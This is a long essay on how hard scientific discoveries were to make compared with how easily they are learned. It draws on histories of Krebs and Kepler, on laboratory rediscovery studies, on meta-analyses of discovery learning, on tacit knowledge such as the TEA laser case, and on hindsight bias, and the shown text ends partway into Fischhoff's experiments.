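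In 1932, after only nine months of work, Krebs had his first big success when he found the cycle by which the liver makes urea. Otto Warburg had taught him a fast and precise way to measure the oxygen use of thin tissue slices, and he used it to test many possible reactions without worrying much about which were likely in theory. In terms of the expected cost c/p, he accepted a low chance of success p because each attempt took little time, so c was also low.

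The same strategy worked less well on the breakdown of food. Krebs started in February 1933, lost his post in April under the new Nazi law against Jewish officials, and resumed in Cambridge in June. That summer he thought of several ways citric acid might fit into the process, but his experiments confirmed none of them. By December he was stuck, and he spent the next two years mostly on amino acids, where he made several other discoveries. He returned to the problem in 1936.

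Krebs later described his discovery of the citric acid cycle as a slow evolution over five years. His notebooks show at least two separate periods of work with different aims, totaling roughly two years. They also contradict an explanation that two of his colleagues found natural, that he had invented the idea of a metabolic cycle while working on urea and then reused it. Biochemists had been discussing cycles since the 1920s, and by 1930 they had evidence for all but one reaction in a proposed cycle. Krebs tested that scheme in 1933 without success. According to Holmes, he did not design his experiments on this problem around looking for a cycle until a few weeks before the discovery.

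Early in 1937 Carl Martius and Franz Knoop worked out how citric acid breaks down, which gave Krebs the connection he had failed to find four years earlier. He then showed that tissue can make citric acid again from one of the products, which completed the cycle. Introductory biology courses now usually cover all this in a lecture or two.

### What papers and textbooks leave out

Very little of this work appears in the publications that scientists and students learn from. In a 1963 talk called *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar criticized the standard order of a paper, which puts the discussion after the methods and results. That order suggests that scientists collect facts with an open mind and work out afterwards what they mean. Medawar thought that they start with a guess, which tells them what to look for, and he wanted the discussion moved to the beginning.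 He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking behind them, not that scientists invent data. This criticism goes further than Feynman's remark about blind alleys, because a paper could list every failed experiment without showing where the idea came from.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that textbook writers mention only the parts of older work that helped to solve the current theory's problems, so earlier scientists appear to have been working on today's questions all along. One of his examples was John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, whose own later accounts suggest that he was interested from early on in the proportions in which chemicals combine. According to Kuhn, Dalton started from questions about the weather and about how water absorbs gases, and came to the chemical problem only when he had nearly solved it. A reader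 of the textbook version would miss the work of finding the right question as well as the failed answers.

Kuhn did not think textbook writers should stop doing this, because students need a short route to the current theory. Even an account that includes the failures can mislead. Kepler's book describes false starts and dead ends in great detail, and readers long took it for a history of his research. Voelkel, building on work by William Donahue, calls it a "pseudohistory". Kepler made it look as though he had turned to physical causes only after the traditional methods had failed completely. But he had used physical reasoning from the start, and he finished his work on the traditional model after doing some of the physical work that comes later in the book. Voelkel thinks Kepler expected other astronomers to object to physics in astronomy and wanted to show them that there was no alternative.

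Holmes believed that day-to-day accounts written from notebooks, if not too compressed, would remove the illusion of a logical path to an inevitable conclusion, according to *In search of that Eureka moment*, a review of his last book in Times Higher Education. Such accounts take years to write, so only a small number of discoveries have one.

### Discoveries made more than once

If several people independently discover the same thing at about the same time, it may have become easy to find. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed well over a hundred such cases, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary ingredients and enough able people.

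The discovery of sunspots fits this argument well. In May 1607 Kepler projected an image of the Sun through a crack in a roof, saw a small dark spot and announced that he had watched Mercury cross the Sun. Within about three years of the telescope's appearance in 1608, Galileo, Thomas Harriot, Christoph Scheiner and Johannes Fabricius had all observed sunspots. Kepler later admitted in print that the spot he had seen was a sunspot.

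In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, holding that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. He argued that many of these would have been multiple discoveries if others working on the same problem had not seen the first publication and stopped.

But repeated discovery doesn't show that a result is easy for any one person to find. Suppose that 1,000 people look for a result independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. There is about a 37% chance that nobody finds it, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Multiple discoveries would then be common even though almost everyone who looked had failed.

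The historian Derek de Solla Price used this model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), comparing scientists to blindfolded people who each reach into a tree for an apple. For 1,000 results with an average of one discoverer each, the model predicts that 184 will have two discoverers, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. Merton's collection contained 179, 51 and 17. The match is impressive but weak evidence for the model, because nobody had counted the results with one discoverer or none, and Price was free to choose the average and the total. If the model is roughly right, more than a third of the results within reach went undiscovered.

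Some items on the lists are also doubtful, such as the field equations for gravity, which long looked like a double discovery by Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert. Hilbert presented his equations on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein's final version. In the late 1990s historians found the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, in which the equations did not hold in all coordinates. Hilbert removed that restriction only in the version published in March 1916, and Renn concludes that he did not discover the equations. Hilbert was also not working independently, because he had hosted Einstein in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, when Einstein lectured there on the problem.

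### Discoveries that came late

A result can take years to discover even when the necessary data or mathematics already exists. In 1600, Kepler already had most of the data he needed, and the mathematics that Einstein lacked in 1912 had been in print for eleven years.

Belief propagation, a method for combining many pieces of uncertain evidence, is a clearer example. Each part of a problem sends its current probabilities to the parts connected to it, which update their own and send them on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the method in 1982 as a way for machines to reason under uncertainty. It needs no modern hardware, and a person could work through a small problem by hand. It would also have been useful to statisticians much earlier.

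Robert Gallager had already invented essentially the same procedure around 1960, to correct errors in messages sent over noisy channels, and he published it in 1962. Pearl evidently did not get it from him, and it was 1996 before Radford Neal, who was working on error-correcting codes with David MacKay, recognised that the two methods were the same.

Gallager accepted approximate answers but applied the method only to codes. Pearl saw that the method was general, but at first he restricted it to networks without loops, where it gives exact answers. The most useful version combines Pearl's generality with Gallager's tolerance for approximation. Everything needed for it was in print by 1982, but in journals with different readers. A language model trained on both literatures might have an advantage in finding such connections.

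Public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, shows how much a discovery can depend on someone asking the right question. The best-known system uses number theory from the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone had asked whether such encryption was possible before 1970, when James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that it was possible in principle. For three years neither he nor his colleagues found a practical way to do it. In 1973 a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a new recruit trained in number theory, who solved it in one evening. GCHQ kept the work secret, and three researchers in the United States independently found the same system in 1977.

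Defenders of the ingredients argument can fairly reply that something was still missing. Public-key encryption, for example, is of little use without computers, and nobody before the computer age had much reason to look for it. But if a reason to look counts as an ingredient, and so does knowing which two papers to combine, the argument can explain any delay and no longer predicts much. It is strongest when a new instrument suddenly makes something visible, as with sunspots.

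### The rising cost of learning

Learning enough to contribute to a field has also become harder. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn, so they study for longer, specialise more narrowly or work in larger teams. In a 2009 study of American inventors, Jones found that the age at first patent, the degree of specialisation and the size of teams had all risen. He also found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their main achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

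These trends could have other causes too. For example, teams may be large because equipment is expensive, and researchers may start later because jobs are scarce. Still, the burden of knowledge affects how we should calculate the gap between discovering a result and learning it. Suppose the discoverer and the student both need five years of training. The discoverer then spends four years on the problem, and the student spends an hour on the result. At 2,000 working hours a year, the ratio is 8,000 to 1 if we leave out the training. If we include it, the ratio is nine years to five, or 1.8 to 1, although the difference is still four years.

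The first ratio applies to someone already trained in the field, and the second to a complete beginner who wants only this one result. Most researchers use the same training many times. According to a review of Holmes's last book in American Scientist, Krebs spent almost his whole career on the chemistry of metabolism, and Holmes thought this kind of concentration was effective because it lets scientists reuse their expertise.

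### Why the historical figures are uncertain

These discovery times leave out the people who failed, largely because libraries keep the papers of those who succeeded. If twenty people each work on a problem for four years and one solves it, the discovery took 80 years of work, but historians will probably mention only four. We know that Kepler missed a sunspot only because he was famous enough that people preserved his mistakes.

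A missing instrument can also delay a discovery, and the delay is easily mistaken for a lack of ideas. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta discusses William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera epidemic fell steadily with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air collecting in low places, but the cause was contaminated water. Djajadikerta argues that no analysis of Farr's records could have produced the idea of a waterborne microbe, because they lacked the necessary information, and that germ theory had to wait for work with microscopes and cultures.

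That is true of the microbe, but John Snow argued as early as 1849 that cholera spread through water. In 1854 he supported this by finding out which water company supplied the houses where people had died, and he needed no new instrument to do it. So part of the delay came from the lack of instruments, and part came from how few people thought the water supply worth investigating.

Finally, the usual comparison is between how long an exceptional person took to discover a result and how long an ordinary person takes to learn it. We can't infer much from Kepler's five years about how long an average astronomer would have needed, and most would probably never have found the ellipse. Kepler's contemporaries also lacked the short explanation that modern students get. According to Plus, Kepler admitted in the introduction to his book that it was hard to read. Psychologists have tried to avoid relying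 on exceptional people by giving ordinary students some of Kepler's data.

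## Laboratory experiments in which people rediscover known results

Kepler's third law relates a planet's period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, to its distance from the Sun. If the period is measured in years and the distance in Earth–Sun distances, the period equals the distance multiplied by its square root. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, so its period is 5.2 × √5.2, or about 11.9 years. Kepler published the law in 1619, more than twenty years after he first looked for a relation between period and distance.

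Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 students the planets' distances and periods and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. The columns had no meaningful labels and the students did not know where the data came from, so they could not recall the law from school. Four found it, and a fifth came very close.

Kepler had a harder problem than the students, so the comparison doesn't show that he was slow. The experimenters gave the students two columns of numbers, chosen because a simple law connects them. Kepler had to decide which quantities to compare. Eight quantities for each planet make 28 possible pairs, and most of them aren't connected by a simple law. He also needed good distances first, which took years of work on the orbits.

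David Helfand, an astronomer, had a class at Quest University Canada work out Kepler's laws from a simulation of planets crossing in front of distant stars, with noisy data and many settings to adjust. *Deriving Kepler's Laws as Kepler Did* (Helfand, 2018) describes how he gave the students a list of things to try but did not mention Kepler. After three and a half hours, they wrote all three laws on the board. Helfand says that describing the laws in a lecture takes 20 minutes, so discovering them took the class about 10 times as long, compared with hundreds or thousands of times as long for Kepler himself. But this was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, and a single student who remembered the laws could have helped the whole class.

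### A simulated genetics laboratory

The bacterium *E. coli* makes an enzyme that breaks down the sugar lactose, but only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod discovered that certain genes keep the enzyme-producing genes switched off until lactose arrives, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for this work. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, Dunbar (1989) gave a version of this problem to 20 McGill University students who had each taken one introductory biology course.

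Dunbar first taught the students about a different set of genes, in which one gene switches others on. He then named three genes, I, P and O, that might control the enzyme and asked the students to find out how. They could remove a gene, change the amount of lactose or combine two sets of genes, which made 120 possible experiments. The computer showed each result immediately. In this version, I and O switched the enzyme off and P did nothing.

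Five of the 20 students discovered that the genes worked by switching the enzyme off, and only two of those five also explained why the O gene had to be next to the genes it controlled. The average student ran 16 experiments in 60 minutes, and those who failed spent about as long as those who succeeded. The students spent 20 hours in total, or four hours per success. If reading the answer takes a minute, discovering it took 240 times as long. Unlike the historical ratios, this ratio includes the time of the people who failed.

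All 20 students began by looking for a gene that switched the enzyme on. They expected removing it to stop production, but removing I or O gave more enzyme. Six students kept their original idea by changing what counted as evidence for it. They picked P because removing it gave the least enzyme, although a normal bacterium produced just as little. Seven others kept looking for a combination that would stop production, and eventually gave up. The remaining seven started asking why I and O had such a large effect, and all five successes came from this group.

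Dunbar then repeated the study with 20 new students and changed P so that it did switch the enzyme on. The mechanism was now more complicated, but 14 students discovered what I and O did, and the average time fell to 38 minutes. Students spent a total of about 54 minutes per discovery, instead of four hours. Dunbar argues that once students had found the gene they were looking for, they were free to think about the results they could not explain. Seeing P switch the enzyme on may also have helped them, because I and O clearly did something else. Under either explanation, the wrong expectation had hindered students more than the complexity of the answer.

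### Testing only what should fit

Peter Wason published the best-known experiment on this kind of mistake in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, then asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. But someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, get a yes both times, and confidently announce the wrong rule. Most people's first announcement was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3, which should fail if the guess is right, would have exposed the mistake.

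Testing cases that should fit a guess can still be sensible. If Wason's rule had been narrower than the guess, for example even numbers below 50 going up by two, then 60, 62, 64 would have got a no. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that looking for confirmation is a reasonable strategy when most tests will contradict the guess anyway, as they often do in research. Dunbar thinks some of the errors in Wason's task come from people's goal of producing a particular result rather than from an inability to reason. Most students in his own experiments failed even though they got plenty of results that contradicted their guess.

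### Searching for hypotheses and for experiments

*Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (Klahr and Dunbar, 1988) described discovery as a search in two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. People use a hypothesis to choose the next experiment, and a surprising result can lead them to a new hypothesis.

*Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes an experiment with BigTrak, a toy tank that people program by pressing keys to enter instructions such as "forward 5" or "fire 2". Twenty students at Carnegie Mellon University, all with some programming experience, learned every key except one marked RPT, for "repeat", which takes a number. They then had up to 45 minutes to find out what RPT did. Seventeen of them began by assuming that the number meant how many times to repeat something, but "RPT 3" actually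 repeats the last three instructions once. Nineteen of the 20 found the rule, after an average of 19.8 minutes and 18 programs.

Many possible experiments are nearly useless. If a program has only one instruction before "RPT 1", the tank does the same thing under almost every hypothesis. A much better test is a program such as "forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2", in which the tank repeats the last two instructions but not the first. Thirteen students found the rule by varying their programs until they happened to run a test like this. The others worked out from earlier results that the number after RPT had to select which instructions to repeat.

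In a second study, ten students had to list as many hypotheses as they could before running any experiments. Five of them listed the correct rule without having seen any data. All ten then solved the problem, after an average of 6.2 minutes of experimenting. Comparing this with 19.8 minutes exaggerates how much effort they saved, because the 6.2 minutes does not seem to include making the list, and the experimenters had also encouraged the students by mentioning that the designers had considered many ways the key could work.

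Children found the task much harder. Of 22 children aged 8 to 11, who had each taken 45 hours of programming lessons, only two discovered the rule, although 14 were certain they had.

### Harder worlds

In *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* (2000), Schunn and Klahr replaced the tank with a milk truck that delivers to six houses, to make the task closer to real science. The truck's mystery key, δ, sorts the last few deliveries by house number or by type of delivery, in increasing or decreasing order. This rule is easy to describe, but only 11 of the 22 students who tried to discover it succeeded, and they took from 30 minutes to nearly three hours. Some of the others wrongly believed they had solved it. Schunn and Klahr reported 16 successes in an earlier paper, apparently about the same students, perhaps because they used a looser standard there.

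Students took four times as long on average with the milk truck as with BigTrak. Part of the difference came from the name of the key, because BigTrak's "Repeat" hints at what the key does and the milk truck's "δ" doesn't. Students had a particular hypothesis in mind during more than 70% of their BigTrak experiments but only 39% of their milk truck experiments. In the rest, they were mostly trying things to see what would happen.

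In *Human Discovery of Laws and Concepts*, Zytkow and Zytkow (1991) let computer science students work on invented worlds for as long as they liked. In one, students had to work out how a goblin's energy depended on its intelligence and appetite. Three of 11 found the complete theory, using between 300 and 1,227 experiments each. One student spent more than 15 hours experimenting, the longest of any student. In another world, students had to predict which of two gremlins would win a fight, and three of 14 succeeded.

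The hardest world disguised the physics of mixing two liquids at different temperatures as a story about pairs of animals whose intelligence became equal. Intelligence stood for temperature and curiosity for mass. None of the eight students came close to finding the full law. Several noticed that certain numbers kept appearing, and one wrote that "strange things happen for 357, 100". These are the boiling points of mercury and water in degrees Celsius. Most of the students would presumably have recognised 100 if the story had been about temperature. Hiding the labels keeps people from recalling the answer, but it also removes knowledge that a scientist working on the real problem would have.

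Regularities were also harder to find in this world than equally complex ones in the simpler worlds. All the students started with systematic experiments, but most soon began choosing values haphazardly. This is another reason to be careful with Qin and Simon's result, because their students had no irrelevant variables. On the other hand, Zytkow and Zytkow point out that Kepler's law would be easier to find if students could choose the distances. They would probably try small whole numbers, and distances of 4 and 9 give periods of exactly 8 and 27.

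### The radiation problem

The clearest measurements of how much a hint helps come from a medical puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor can use rays to destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

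Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had people first read a story about a general who, to capture a fortress, divides his army into small groups that approach along different roads and attack together. The story contains the solution to the medical problem, but the reader has to translate it. After people had tried the problem, the experimenters told those who had read the story that it might help.

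Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the results of these and later experiments. About 10% of people solved the problem without the story, about 30% after reading it, and about 80% once they also knew that the story might help. The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* gives a range of 75% to 92% for the final figure. The last column of the table shows how many people would have to try the problem, on average, for one of them to solve it.

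| What people had | Share who solved it | People per success |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | About 10% | 10 |
| The problem and the story | About 30% | 3.3 |
| The problem, the story and the advice to use it | About 80% | 1.25 |

These success rates run from something like discovery most of the way to learning. If people were then told the solution, nearly everyone could presumably repeat it. Going from 10% to 80% makes success eight times as likely, which equals three bits in the terms of Levin's search, since 2^3 = 8. The story accounts for about 1.6 of these bits and the advice to use it for about 1.4. The advice contains no information about rays or tumours, but, as Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain, it saves people from having to notice that the story is relevant.

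The last step may be somewhat overstated, because people who got the advice also got a second try at the problem. Still, about half of them had just read what they needed and did not use it until somebody pointed it out. Similarly, the two halves of belief propagation appeared in different journals and went unconnected for years.

Whether people connect the story to the problem also depends on circumstances unrelated to the content. Needham and Begg (1991) report that people were more likely to use the idea without prompting after reading two stories instead of one. But when other researchers had a new experimenter present the medical problem, in a different ink and typeface, the benefit of the second story disappeared. Outside the laboratory, a useful idea is one of thousands that a researcher has read about, perhaps years earlier, so the 30% figure is probably much too high for research.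 Cushen (2012), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, notes that laboratory studies offer little evidence that people use distant analogies spontaneously, although many people believe analogies are important for creative problem solving.

But people may use an earlier idea without realising it. Schunn and Dunbar (1996) gave 80 students a simple problem about viruses one day and Dunbar's gene problem the next. For half the students, the answer to the virus problem was that an enzyme kept the virus from reproducing, so both problems involved one thing holding back another. Excluding three students who got the virus problem wrong, 16 of 39 (41%) in this group solved the gene problem, compared with 8 of 38 (21%) in the other group. No student in the more successful group mentioned the virus problem while thinking aloud about the gene problem.

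Some of the students in that group had solved the virus problem by experiment, and the experimenters had told the others the answer. Eight of the 19 who discovered the answer and eight of the 20 who were told it solved the gene problem. Discovery therefore gave no visible advantage, though the groups are too small to rule out a moderate one. The main result is borderline, because if the virus problem made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

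### What the experimenter supplies

Everyone in these experiments knew that there was an answer. One student in the gremlin world gave up after 178 experiments, "frustrated at the fact that the system contained so many inconsistencies". The system was in fact consistent, since three of his classmates found a theory that predicted every result. A scientist who reached the same conclusion as this student might be right, and would have to decide whether to keep looking without knowing if there was a law to find. Experimenters could study this decision by including some worlds with no simple law and measuring how long people keep looking.

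The experimenters had also chosen the problem and usually named the variables that might matter. Dunbar's students started with three candidate genes, while Jacob and Monod first had to find out which genes were involved.

Each experiment also took the students only a few keystrokes, whereas Krebs had to prepare fresh tissue. Zytkow and Zytkow mention that when they delayed the computer's response by even a few seconds, students ran fewer experiments before starting to build theories. People who have to wait weeks for a result might therefore search quite differently, and the laboratory success rates may not apply to them.

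The longest tasks lasted hours, while real discoveries can take years. Schunn and Klahr ask whether scientists just do more of the same things or need different strategies. Even if they just do more of the same, small differences in difficulty could add up. The BigTrak task requires one main insight and the milk truck task at least two. If a discovery required ten, and half of the people who reached each one got past it, about one in 1,000 would finish. Nobody has tested whether real discoveries work this way, and scientists can share partial results, which most of these students could not.

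Most of these studies also measured only discovery. They recorded how long students took to find a rule, but did not teach the same rule to a comparable group and test both groups' understanding afterwards. Education researchers have made that comparison many times, because teachers need to know whether discovery is worth the extra hours.

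## Classroom experiments comparing discovery with instruction

To find out what one factor does in an experiment, a scientist changes that factor and keeps everything else the same. Children can learn this rule from a teacher or work it out for themselves. *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (Klahr and Nigam, 2004) compared these two ways of learning it in 112 children aged 8 to 10.

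The children used two ramps to find out what affects how far a ball rolls. They could change the steepness, the surface, the length of the run and the type of ball. A child who compares a golf ball on a steep, smooth ramp with a rubber ball on a shallow, rough one can't be sure what effect steepness has, because the ball and surface differ too. For half the children, the experimenter set up good and bad comparisons and explained why only the good ones gave a clear answer. The other half continued designing their own experiments, with no explanation or feedback.

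Each child then designed four more experiments. Klahr and Nigam counted a child as having mastered the method if at least three of the four were sound, and left out eight children who had known it from the start. Of the 52 children who had the lesson, 40 mastered the method, compared with 12 of the 52 who had no lesson. That is one success for every 1.3 children with the lesson and one for every 4.3 without it, so discovery took about 3.3 times as many children per success.

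Klahr and Nigam found no clear evidence that children understand a method better if they discover it themselves, as supporters of discovery learning often claim even when they accept that discovery is slower. A week later, they asked the children to criticise two flawed science-fair posters. Those who had discovered the method made 13.8 valid criticisms on average, and those who had learned it from the lesson made 12.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Children who had not mastered it made eight or nine. Schunn and Dunbar's virus problem likewise gave no visible advantage to students who had discovered the answer.

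The 12 discoverers were probably more able than average, so comparing everyone in the two groups is safer. All the children who had the lesson, successful or not, averaged about 11.5 criticisms, compared with 10.2 for the other group. The lesson gave a large advantage on the method itself but only a small one on the broader task.

Klahr and Nigam deliberately used extreme versions of both approaches. The psychologists David Dean and Deanna Kuhn objected that a single session is too short for discovery, because children tend to develop this skill gradually when they meet the same kind of problem many times. They may be right, but that would mean discovery takes longer than instruction.

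### Combining the trials

Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, combined the results of 164 studies. In 108 of them, one group had to find something out without help and another received teaching, feedback or worked solutions. The second group did better by 0.38 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student who had help will do better than a random student who didn't about 61% of the time.

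The other 56 studies looked at guided discovery, in which students get hints or regular feedback, or have to explain their reasoning. These students outperformed the comparison groups by 0.30 standard deviations. But some comparison groups worked without help or had only a textbook, so the result doesn't show that guided discovery beats a good explanation by that much. According to the Mathematical Musings blog post *Yes, actually*, people cite the paper in support of explicit instruction, although the paper's answer to the question in its title is closer to yes.

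The disadvantage of unassisted discovery was much larger while students were still learning (0.95 standard deviations) than on tests afterwards (0.35). Different studies contributed to the two figures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a final test measures only part of the disadvantage. The average advantage of instruction was 0.67 in studies from leading journals and only 0.01 in unpublished studies. If studies with clear results are more likely to be published, the true average is probably below 0.38.

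### Worked examples

Unassisted discovery did worst against worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step. It trailed them by 0.63 standard deviations. In 1985 Sweller and Cooper had some students solve algebra problems while others studied worked examples of the same kind. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on their paper, the two groups spent the same amount of time, but the students who studied examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure, so they had learned to solve one type of equation rather than algebra in general.

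Later research supports the main finding. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations across 55 studies. Most of the comparisons were with ordinary practice problems, which may be a weak alternative. *The worked-example effect* (Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues) used a stronger one, a computer tutor that helped students as they solved problems, and compared it with and without examples. Students who also had examples learned about as much in less time. Examples can also teach more than narrow procedures. Zhu and Simon found that students who learned factorisation from examples could tell when the method applied. A class in China used the same approach for a three-year course in algebra and geometry.

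The usual explanation is that searching for a solution takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Sweller traces the idea to an experiment in which students had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two moves. For example, 15 becomes 45, then 16, then 48, then 19. Most students solved the problems, but few noticed the pattern, because comparing the current number with the target and choosing the next move left them little capacity to notice what the solutions had in common. Someone who reads a worked example doesn't have to search, and can pay attention to why each step follows.

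If this is right, an example that is hard to read should lose its advantage. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes a test of this with geometry problems. When the diagram and the explanation were separate, students had to keep looking from one to the other, and the examples were no better than practice problems. Moving the explanation into the diagram restored the benefit. How hard a result is to learn therefore depends on details as small as where the text goes.

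The benefit also shrinks as students gain experience, and can reverse. An expert already recognises the type of problem and gains little from reading every step.

### Trying first and learning the answer afterwards

Manu Kapur, who studies learning, argues that students gain from attempting a problem before they know how to solve it, even if they fail, as long as a teacher then explains the solution. He calls this productive failure. In one of his lessons, students see how many goals three footballers scored each year and try to invent a measure of who was most consistent. The teacher then compares their imperfect measures with the standard deviation and explains what it does better.

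In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which students worked on problems either before or after the lesson. Students who tried the problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of understanding and of applying the idea to new problems. They were no better at carrying out procedures. Sinha told Tech & Learning that students who only need to calculate a standard deviation do as well with the lesson first.

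The size of this effect is uncertain. Kapur invented the method, and the search covered only studies that cited his work or appeared in an earlier review. In about half of the comparisons, the groups differed in more than the order of the lesson, for example in who taught them. Corrections for unpublished studies usually lower an estimate, but Sinha and Kapur's raised theirs to 0.87, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

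Productive failure is compatible with the case for instruction because every student gets the explanation. Most never discover the principle themselves, and nobody expects them to. The trials that Alfieri and colleagues combined mainly tested whether students should have help at all, while Sinha and Kapur studied when the lesson should come. They also found that it should come first for younger children and for general skills such as designing experiments. Klahr and Nigam taught young children a general skill, so both bodies of research predict their result.

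Working memory may explain part of this. Older students know enough to produce several rough solutions, and they learn from these what a good solution has to achieve. Younger children often know too little to do this, so the attempt takes up their attention without preparing them for the answer.

This research also gives some reason to doubt that polished exposition is the best way to learn. Trying first helped more when the teacher discussed the students' own wrong solutions, which a polished account leaves out. Some of the time people spend on failed attempts therefore improves their understanding, although a ratio of discovery time to learning time treats all of it as added difficulty. These students spent hours rather than years on their mistakes, so a few well-chosen ones may be enough to get the benefit.

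### Why the trials say little about the size of the gap

The trials leave little doubt that, on average, people learn more if someone explains the principle to them at some point. It is much harder to infer from these trials how much effort discovery takes at the frontier of research.

Most of these trials give both groups a similar amount of time and compare their scores, so a difference of 0.38 standard deviations doesn't show how many times longer discovery takes. The unit also depends on how much the students differ from one another, so the same gain in knowledge looks large in a uniform class and small in a mixed one. Classroom test scores could not express a difference like the one the mathematics tutor Skycak points out in *Why I'm So Against Discovery Learning*: mathematicians took generations to get from algebra to calculus, while schools now cover the same ground in about five years.

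Researchers also have to choose principles that some students can discover within a lesson or two, which keeps the measured gap between discovery and instruction small. With harder principles, every student in the discovery group would fail, and researchers would learn only that the task was too hard. The ratio was about 3.3 for Klahr and Nigam's children, roughly 240 for Dunbar's genetics students, and between 200 and 8,000 for Kepler, depending on what counts as learning.

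Skycak tutored an exceptionally able student who never thought of factoring as a way to solve quadratic equations. But after learning to multiply out brackets, the student worked out another method with a few hints, then derived the general formula by himself. In calculus he needed full explanations. This is one tutor's recollection, but it fits the idea that people can discover the next step much more easily than a result several steps away.

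### What papers do not teach

The students in these trials could learn what they needed from a teacher or a page of text, but scientists often can't, because some of their skill is tacit knowledge, which they use without putting it into words. Collins and Evans write in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that people can gain this knowledge only through social interaction, such as working beside someone who already has it.

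The best-known case is the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a powerful gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the tube, and announced the laser in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

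Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several of the scientists had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had sent someone to work for a time at a laboratory that had one. Scientists twice tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

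Contact with the experts did not guarantee success either, because they did not fully understand their own machines. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the metal electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found these electrodes impossible to make. A second group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with pieces of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

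Some of the difficulty of building the laser from papers came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article was always enough to prove they had done it but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins does not claim that doing this was impossible, and he chose a new experimental field in which tacit knowledge would be easy to see. Mathematical proofs probably depend less on tacit knowledge.

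Even for one result, the gap between discovering it and learning it depends on who is learning. Learning to build the laser took a few days for someone who had built one before and months for some groups that could visit an expert. Groups that had only the papers gave up before they succeeded. AI agents that fail to reproduce a result even when they have the paper may have a similar problem.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes an even longer delay. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how long a crystal keeps vibrating. The Russians hung their sapphire cylinders from fine threads, and one of their papers mentioned a "fatty film" on the thread. According to an editorial in *Nature*, Western researchers tried various lubricants for years before learning that one of the Russians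 sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear.

That detail and the advice that banister rail is good enough would each have fitted into one sentence of the paper. Much of what scientists call tacit knowledge may be just as easy to write down, if people knew that readers needed it. A later article on the TEA laser came close to including everything, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the measurements were right.

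## Why a known answer looks easy to find

The Russians who measured sapphire did not explain in their papers how they greased the thread, probably because it didn't occur to them that readers would need to know. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how much of your knowledge others share and how easily they could work out the rest. Hindsight bias is a similar tendency to overestimate how predictable past events were. Both make it hard for someone who knows a result to judge how difficult it was to find.

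### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events that they were unlikely to know about. One was a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students read that the Gurkhas were few but brave and that the British officers became cautious only after some bad defeats. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

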